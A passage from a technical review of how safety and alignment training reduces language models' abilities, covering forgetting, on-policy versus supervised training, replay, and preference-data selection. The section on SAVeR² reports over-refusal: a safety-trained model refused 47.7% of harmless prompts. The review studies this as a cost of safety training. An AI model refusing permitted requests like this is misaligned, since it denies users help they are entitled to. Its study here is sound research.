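| 20 updates on bare answers at three times the learning rate | 22.5 | 94.8 |

Sheikh got these scores by opening the reasoning block for the model, so that it had to think before it answered. Without this step, neither copy opened the block after the 20 updates on instructions, and each solved at most about a third of the problems. With the block opened for it, the once-trained model could still solve 94.7% of them, so it had only stopped thinking first on its own.

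The drilled model also often stopped partway, even with the block open. Sheikh tried adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early. After the instruction updates, this recovered 41% of the drilled model's extra loss relative to the once-trained model. After the bare-answer updates, it recovered only 6.5%, which counted as lost competence under the threshold set in advance.

Retraining overturned this conclusion. One update on new mathematics problems raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in all, closed 98% of its gap to the once-trained model. Because these problems might have taught the model mathematics, Sheikh also tried 20 updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. These closed 98% of the gap after the instruction updates and 97% after the bare-answer updates. The drilled model could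 evidently still do the mathematics even though no prompt Sheikh tried had revealed it, so a failed prompt is poor evidence that a skill is gone.

This result may not extend to the safety tax, for two reasons. First, Sheikh used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, whereas Huang and colleagues changed all the weights. Second, the model could already do the mathematics before any of this training. When Sheikh taught it something it couldn't do, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed answer length, the harsh instruction updates wiped out the new skill however the model had learned it.

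Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found the same lost habit in four open-weight reasoning models fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. The models quickly stopped producing valid chains of thought, but in several settings their accuracy stayed high when they did produce one. Those cases may have been the easier questions, so this is weaker evidence than a test that forces the model to reason every time.

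*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to answering this question for safety training. Training on DirectRefusal's safety examples cut s1.1-7B's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, well below the 40.2% of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. When s1.1-7B rephrased the examples before training on them, it scored 48.7% and was only slightly less safe. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, but these results don't show whether the model that scored 18.5% still had its earlier reasoning ability.

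Applying Sheikh's format-only retraining to that damaged model would be a good way to test whether the lost ability was erased or is only harder to bring out. The test would need a control, such as the chat model given the same retraining. Recipes like the one behind s1 teach a model to reason with about a thousand examples, so a fast recovery would be weak evidence that the ability had survived unless it was clearly faster than the original learning.

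### Is safety training shallow?

If safety training changed behaviour only superficially, we would expect it to hide skills more often than it erases them. The best-known evidence that the change is superficial comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later, as the training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal.

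Other work supports a broader version of the idea. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program has to be to get a given performance out of a model. After pretraining, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte, which suggests that post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off the neurons that two chat models relied on for reasoning, and concluded that the models' safety doesn't depend on deep reasoning.

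None of this shows that safety training leaves mathematical ability intact. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful requests, and the neuron experiment tests whether safety needs reasoning, not whether safety training damages reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* makes a similar point about work that traces refusals to a few components of a network. Such findings suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested, but they don't show that safety as a whole is an added filter or that the rest of the network is unchanged. The 39-point drop in s1.1-7B shows that training only on refusals can have large effects elsewhere.

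The shallowness of safety training is also a poor argument that safety doesn't reduce ability. Qi and colleagues treat shallowness as a defect, because a model whose safety depends on the first few words of its response is easily made to behave unsafely. Deeper safety training might reduce ability more, and evidence about the shallow kind can't rule that out.

### Why the difference matters

A user who gets a wrong answer is no better off because the weights could have produced the right one. Sheikh describes the drilled model's reasoning as "gone in practice" for anyone who fine-tunes it and stops there. Even when a better prompt would help, the user has to realise that something is missing and then find the prompt, and worked examples make every request longer. Retraining requires access to the weights, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that it can weaken refusals even when the data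 is harmless. The ordinary score is therefore a fair measure of the loss to users, even when it overstates how much ability the model has lost.

If the lost skill is hidden rather than erased, the tradeoff is less likely to be necessary, because the model is large enough to hold both the skill and the safe behaviour in one set of weights. That doesn't mean both can be active at once. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that removing reasoning-related neurons from two small DeepSeek-R1 models made them safer, while removing random neurons didn't. The paper suggests that reasoning may mask safety in these models, and that the two may even be mutually exclusive. But a model that reasons badly may also be worse at giving harmful help, which would look like better safety.

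A model rarely has to refuse and solve equations in the same answer, and some repairs already come close to restoring one ability without losing the other. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, restoring refusals left performance on other tasks largely intact, except on one reading test. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a weight edit that, without retraining, moved damaged abilities back towards their original level while keeping the gains from fine-tuning and the model's safety. In both papers, though, ordinary fine-tuning had caused the loss of ability or safety. Evidence against a necessary safety tax would have to come from a repair that restores ability lost through safety training and leaves the model just as safe.

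## Why does some training cause more forgetting than other training?

Two models can learn the same task equally well but differ greatly in how much they forget of everything else. The best-supported explanation is that a model forgets more the further training moves its answers from the ones it already tended to give. This explains well why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause different amounts of forgetting, and it may explain why training on stock refusals does so much damage. It is less reliable for predicting which of two fine-tuning runs will do more harm.

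### Learning the same task in two ways

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares SFT and reinforcement learning as ways to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Both methods used the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models. The reinforcement learning was GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dozens of models were trained with different settings to find the best trade-offs each method could achieve between the new skill and average performance on six unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, performance on the unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, and in mathematics it fell sharply even for small gains.

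SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the person or model that wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning minimises

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $A$, the advantage, is positive for answers that score above the model's average on that prompt and negative for those below it. The methods therefore differ in two ways. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in its current state, and it also pushes the model away from bad answers.

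Shenfeld and colleagues tried two hybrids of GRPO and SFT on the chemistry task to find out which difference between the methods matters. One sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. The other trained on a fixed set of good and bad answers from outside the model, and it behaved like SFT. So the protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data.

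Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in larger models. They measured the gain on the task they trained and the average drop on other tests, two of which tested safety. These are their results in percentage points, with SFT answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
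|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, so part of its larger drop on other tasks in that experiment may come from learning more. That can't explain the arithmetic results, where reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing on other tasks. In most cases, reinforcement learning forgot roughly as little without a KL penalty, and it still forgot little when a simpler algorithm replaced GRPO.

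Some of this forgetting may be hidden. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero, which looks more like the model answering every request as if it were a puzzle than losing its command of English. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT changed more than the format. They compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

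### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a single quantity that would predict forgetting for any training method. Finding one takes hundreds of runs, so they built a toy version of the problem with a small image network. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. In one SFT version, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity.

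Forgetting followed a single curve for both methods when they plotted it against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the further training. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The size of the change in the weights did much worse, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58, and so did the change in internal activations, at 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models the fit was looser but still good, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Computing this divergence takes no data from old tasks, so developers could monitor it during training.

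A close fit doesn't show that the distance causes the forgetting. For a more direct test, the researchers worked out which labels would make the network always right while moving it as little as possible. Suppose any even digit is correct, and the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The nearest network that is always correct gives each even digit 0.2, and its divergence from the original is $\ln(0.2/0.18)\approx 0.11$. A network that always answers "0" is also always correct, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.18)\approx 1.71$.

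SFT on these nearest labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another experiment, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old skills only because it leaves the network close to where it started, and SFT can do the same if it has suitable answers to train on.

Using a larger model didn't prevent substantial forgetting here, unlike in Bai and colleagues' RLHF experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with higher scores, but all three reached high accuracy on the new task only with a lot of forgetting.

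### Why on-policy training stays close to the start

Take one prompt, and let $p$ be the model's current probabilities over answers and $S$ the set of correct ones. The model samples some answers, and training reinforces those in $S$. With a reward of 1 or 0, the update pulls the model towards its own answers with the wrong ones removed:

$$p(y\mid S)=\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\ \text{ for correct } y,\qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

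If the model used one correct method three times as often as another, it still does. Now compare this target with any other distribution $q$ that always gives a correct answer. A short calculation gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. So filtering the model's own answers is the smallest change that makes the model always right. Training moves the model a step towards that distribution, samples from the updated model, and repeats. SFT on outside answers does not favor small changes, because it pulls the model towards whatever the author wrote, even if the model would almost never have written it.

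Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to the nearest perfect model, but only for families of models with a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that the theorem also uses the divergence of the trained model from the original, whereas the forgetting curve uses the divergence of the original from the trained model. This may not matter much in practice, since the theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy experiment ($R^2=0.93$).

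On-policy training also can't stay close to the original model when $-\log p(S)$ is large. If a model already refuses a harmful request 40% of the time, making it always refuse requires a divergence of at least 0.92. If it refuses 1% of the time, the minimum is 4.6, and on-policy training will rarely come across a refusal to reinforce. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation that used bell curves in place of a language model. Their version of reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from what the model already did.

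### Where the rule is less reliable

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in 18 of their own runs. That gives an R² of 0.27, far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although the 0.27 comes from a straight-line fit and the 0.71 from a curve.

The low correlation comes partly from pooling three tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. Learning arithmetic puzzles by SFT produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250, while learning general knowledge by SFT produced 3 to 48, yet both caused similar drops in performance elsewhere. If we calculate the correlation separately for each task from the published numbers, it is 0.75 for following instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. These figures are rough because each task had only six runs, and they mostly reflect reinforcement learning having both low divergence and low forgetting. When we compare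 pairs of SFT runs on the same model and task, the run with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six pairs.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why the rule might fail. It proves that the divergence *on an old task* limits how much performance on that task can fall. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version of such a limit is Pinsker's inequality:

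$$\text{drop in score}\;\le\;\sqrt{D_{\text{old}}/2},$$

so a divergence of 0.02 on the old task can reduce the score by at most 10 percentage points. The divergence on the new task is only a stand-in for this, and the paper argues that staying close there prevents forgetting only if the old and new data are similar enough. Harmful requests don't look much like equations, so the stand-in may be poor for safety training.

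Another result from Chen and colleagues fits the theory less well. In "self-SFT", they sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them. By the argument above, these answers come from the nearest distribution that is always correct, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. But when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge this way, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the larger model's answers.

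Even when the training target is close to the original model, training can probably push the model past it. Self-SFT makes two passes over at most five answers per prompt, and the model can become far more certain of those answers than it was. The measured divergence supports this, at 39.3 for self-SFT and 4.1 for reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting and the model still learned the task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar contrast in training models to reason more briefly. Accuracy held up when the current model kept generating the training answers, but fell substantially when they came from a fixed set.

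If overshooting is the problem, a lower learning rate should also reduce forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested this in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. On-policy answers gave no consistent advantage, and in one setting a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting while the student learned the task about as well. In Chen and colleagues' self-SFT experiments, lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same performance on the new task. A teacher's probabilities carry more information per token than a single written answer, which may be why a lower learning rate was enough in distillation.

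### Refusals in the model's own words

A reasoning model would rarely write DirectRefusal's one-line thought on its own, so those data are about as far from the model's usual output as safety data can be. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues tested whether this distance causes the loss by having s1.1-7B rephrase each thought and each refusal separately. They kept the original text when a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions.

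They did the same with STAR-1 and R1-ACT, two datasets whose examples reason about the request before answering. Before safety training, s1.1-7B had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers to 38.3% of the harmful prompts. Afterwards, the percentages were:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rephrased | Safety, original text | Safety, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
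| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rephrasing recovered about 77% of the lost reasoning for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. R1-ACT is the clearest evidence that the loss was avoidable, because the model regained 21 points with no change in average safety. With DirectRefusal, the model may have regained some of its reasoning by becoming less safe. Its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

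Xie and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that were rephrased. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rephrased to 66.4% when all were. The models that reasoned better also wrote answers to mathematics problems that were more like the original model's. This similarity is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that starts refusing to solve equations will write different text and also get the answers wrong.

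Even with rephrasing, the model's reasoning score ended up 9 to 16 points below the original. Safety training doesn't seem to require this remaining loss either. With LoRA and a lower learning rate, the model trained on the rephrased DirectRefusal data scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety, with no average loss in reasoning. The same settings didn't make the model any safer when it was trained on the original refusals. Data close to what the model would already write seem to require only small changes to the model, which leave its other abilities intact.

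Rephrased data are still not on-policy, because the model wrote them with the refusal in its context and they stay fixed while the model changes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch is a second source of the tax. In its method, the model answers a harmful question as it normally would. A frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction added to its prompt, then computes its own probabilities for every token of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

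The two sets of probabilities differ most in the first 10 tokens and much less after about the 30th, so most of the correction applies to the early tokens, where the model decides whether to comply. Ordinary SFT weights every token of a long answer equally, including hundreds that have little to do with that decision. Fu and colleagues report that this method balances safety and reasoning better than SFT on fixed answers that the model had written itself. The largest gains were on small models, with 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

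### Which preference pairs do the damage

DPO usually works from a fixed dataset of answer pairs, so it is off-policy too. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the pairs that cause the most forgetting. Their most useful measure is the gap between the original model's average log-probability per token for the preferred answer $y_w$ and for the rejected answer $y_l$:

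$$\Delta p=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x).$$

A large positive gap means that the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, so the model has little to learn from the pair. DPO still gives these pairs the same weight as the rest at the start of training, because it scores each pair by how far the model has moved from its starting point, and that distance is initially zero for every pair. A large negative gap means that the model strongly favours the rejected answer, and reversing that preference takes a big change.

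Kim and colleagues sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into five equal groups by the size of this gap, counting positive gaps as riskier, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. Training on the group with the smallest gaps lowered the average score on five general tests by 0.08 points, while training on the group with the largest gaps lowered it by 3.48. The model also learned least about people's preferences from the largest-gap group, gaining 1.75 points against 3.33. Forgetting followed a similar pattern when the comparisons were sorted by the difference in length between the two answers, with a loss of 0.38 points for the lowest group and 2.19 for the highest.

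Their selection method, BALIGN, combines both measures with a third, the overlap in vocabulary with general test material, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The table gives the general ability lost, then the gain in how often the model ranks new pairs as people did, both in points:

| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
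| Llama 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved between 58% and 97% of BALIGN's reduction in forgetting, so most of the benefit came from training on less data. Careful selection mattered more for alignment, which improved less with the random pairs than with the full dataset, and slightly more with BALIGN's pairs.

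The remaining loss is small, between 0.13 and 0.93 points on average, but precise instruction following fell by 1 to 2 points in all four cases. The alignment score only measures which of two written answers a model gives a higher probability, so it doesn't show whether the models would refuse a harmful request.

### Safety training with verifiable rewards

Huang and colleagues left open whether safety training by reinforcement learning would also damage reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. One baseline is plain GRPO, which rewards only whether the answer is safe. The paper's method rewards four things separately: recognising the danger in the chain of thought, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice along with the refusal. A second language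 model grades each one.

The full method also trains on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems at the same time. When the safety gradient points against the reasoning gradient, it removes the conflicting part before taking the step. These are the average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge:

| Model size | Original | SFT on STAR-1 | GRPO, safety reward only | SAVeR² |
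|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

Plain GRPO lost less reasoning ability than SFT at every model size, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but at 7 billion parameters the difference was only 0.3 points. On-policy training alone evidently doesn't protect reasoning when the reward is only about safety. SAVeR² preserved reasoning better than plain GRPO and was also safer, with an average safety score of 92.8 at 7 billion parameters, compared with 78.7 for plain GRPO.

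Sun, Liu and colleagues describe their method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", which is too strong. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient guarantees only that a very small training step won't harm performance on the reasoning problems in the training mix. The 7-billion-parameter model still fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, which looks like ten fewer problems solved out of 166. It scored 30.1% without the added reasoning problems and 32.5% without the gradient correction, so the added problems seem to have protected programming more than the correction did. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on a general-knowledge test. The method also lowered the general-knowledge score of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 86.6% to 85.3%.

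The larger side effect was over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of the harmless test prompts. After SAVeR² training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the researchers added harmless prompts to the training data. The headline safety results appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because its scores on two safety tests match them. The version that refused 22.3% averaged 96.1% on those two tests, compared with 99.0% for the other version.

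## Does training on old and new data together prevent the loss?

Mixing old data into alignment training usually prevents most of the loss of ability, often with little harm to the alignment. This is good evidence that much of the tax comes from training on old and new data in sequence. Teaching safety during pretraining has given less consistent results, with some models losing nothing and others losing a few points.

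### What mixing can show

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, with an error of $(a+b-2)^2$ on an old task and $(a-2)^2$ on a new one. If we start at $a=b=0$ and train on the old task, both weights rise to 1 and the old error falls to zero. If we then train on the new task alone, $a$ rises to 2, which solves the new task but raises the old error to 1. Training on both tasks together leads to $a=2$, $b=0$, where both errors are zero. Training on the new task alone can't reach this solution because the new error doesn't depend on $b$, so $b$ stays at 1.

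If the new error were $(a+b-3)^2$, no weights would solve both tasks, and joint training would reach a compromise such as $a+b=2.5$. So we need to look at the scores on both tasks. If training on old data restores the old ability only as the new behaviour gets worse, the tasks may conflict, or the model may be too small for both.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove a related result for a simplified language model that goes through DPO and then SFT. Let $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ be the two training errors, $\hat\theta$ the weights at the end and $\lambda$ the importance we give to DPO. For some datasets, the average value of

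$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\hat\theta)+(1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big]$$

stays above a fixed positive number for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, even when both stages are very long. More training doesn't close the gap, because the second stage keeps pulling the model away from what it learned in the first. The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that every dataset behaves this way.

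The paper's simplest remedy is to take a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. On average, this is the same as training on the weighted sum of the two losses, but it needs much less memory. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the paper's joint methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by up to 31% in how often a judge preferred the model's answers, while using a similar amount of computation.

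### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

The best-known use of old data against an alignment tax is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. Ordinary PPO made the models better at following instructions but worse at several standard language tests. The researchers then added a second term to the objective, in a method they call PPO-ptx:

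$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\phi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

The first term is the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus the usual KL penalty, with $\beta=0.02$. The second term, with weight $\gamma=27.8$, is larger when the model $\pi_\phi$ predicts GPT-3's pretraining text well, so training now penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting that text.

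Ouyang and colleagues used eight passages of pretraining text for each of the 256,000 answers that a model wrote in training, or about two million passages in all. This doubled the training time. With only four passages per answer, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, the model got better human ratings in early experiments, but training took several times as long. Even with eight passages per answer, training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

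The table gives the largest model's scores on SQuADv2 (questions about a passage), DROP (questions about a passage, often requiring counting or arithmetic) and French-to-English translation. The last column is the recovery fraction, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
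| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |

Training on the pretraining text as well recovered at least two thirds of each loss, except on zero-shot DROP. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored higher than GPT-3.

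Forgetting probably doesn't explain the loss on zero-shot DROP. A 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the contractors' example answers (SFT) scored 15.79, so SFT alone can produce most of the loss. (PPO started from a slightly different SFT model, whose training data included 10% pretraining text.) But with worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3, so it could still do the task. One likely reason for its low zero-shot score is that DROP's scoring penalises extra words. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model gives it inside a correct ten-word sentence, only three of the ten words match, and the answer scores about 0.46 out of 1. Contractors may well prefer the full sentence, and training on more web text wouldn't change that preference.

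The few-shot losses are harder to attribute to style. With worked examples, the PPO model still scored almost 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2. PPO-ptx had no loss, so this drop was preventable.

Adding pretraining text preserved alignment fairly well, since contractors liked the answers about as much, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Giving the pretraining text more weight (a larger $\gamma$) lowered the reward, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that standard remedies for forgetting also reduce reward.

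Truthfulness suffered more. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 19.3% of the time. PPO raised this to 52.4%, but PPO-ptx raised it only to 28.5%. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 25.1% as GPT-3, 75.2% with PPO and 68.9% with PPO-ptx. With one other prompt, the largest model did better with PPO-ptx than with PPO. Web text contains these misconceptions, so training on it can bring back errors that alignment was supposed to remove. Choosing the old text more carefully might avoid this.

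Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as a replacement for training on the old data. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but this did not fix the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell substantially. InstructGPT's training prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness, so these results concern the tax from learning to follow instructions and provide little evidence about the tax from learning to refuse.

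### Replay without the original data

OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data, but people who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its original training data. Nemotron 3 Super is an exception, an open model whose post-training data are public. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning it on a mix that included some of those data, along with examples and long reasoning traces for replay.

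When the data are private, the model can write its own. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct nothing but the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It wrote passages that looked like pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with the loss

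$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

They tried two versions of $L_{\text{replay}}$. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions on that text and the current model's. With the KL version, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. This worked equally well with the model's own text and with public pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3.

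Replaying OLMo 3's data with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because Llama had never learned to predict that text, so the "old" data were in effect another new task. The KL penalty only discourages changes to the predictions the model already makes, whatever the text. The choice of loss therefore matters when replaying substitute data.

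Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, also used substitute data, with better results. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models on web navigation and on Basque, mixing in public instruction data or web text in place of the data Meta had used. Replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and Basque question answering by 2%. This is compatible with the Verilog result, because Kotha and Liang measured performance on the new task and Marek and colleagues measured it on the old ones. If old and new training were always in competition, we would expect replay to slow learning of the new task, and these results show that it needn't. In small models that Kotha and Liang trained from scratch, the right amount of replay helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much new data.

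Replay requires extra training steps. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps go to old data, training on the same amount of new data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so an even mix doubles the number. Marek and colleagues found that replay can offset this increase because it let them use a high learning rate. Without replay, avoiding forgetting requires a low learning rate and therefore many steps.

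A more serious limit is that a small sample can miss rare skills entirely. If one document in 100,000 uses a particular skill, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, while InstructGPT's two million passages would contain about 20. Replay may still protect the skill if it depends on the same weights as more common ones, but if replay fails, an average over a few popular tests wouldn't reveal the loss. Text that the model writes without a prompt resembles pretraining data, so it may also contain few long chains of thought, which are the most important thing to preserve in a reasoning model.

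Replay also can't prevent the loss when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some of its English with every gain in Spanish, even with replay. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is only 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model of this size.

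This is a real tradeoff, at least for a model of fixed size, and it could contribute to the tax in small models that have trained for a very long time. It probably doesn't explain the 30-point drop in s1.1-32B's reasoning in Huang and colleagues' experiment with DirectRefusal, because a thousand refusals with the same one-line thought contain very little to store.

### Mixing other tasks into safety training

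Huang and colleagues tied their safety tax to a pipeline in which safety training comes last, with no other data mixed in. The most direct check would be to repeat the DirectRefusal training with reasoning problems added. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless requests that DeepSeek-R1 had answered with full reasoning. In one version of the safe responses, the model checks each request against eight categories of harm before refusing, and in another it refuses without reasoning.

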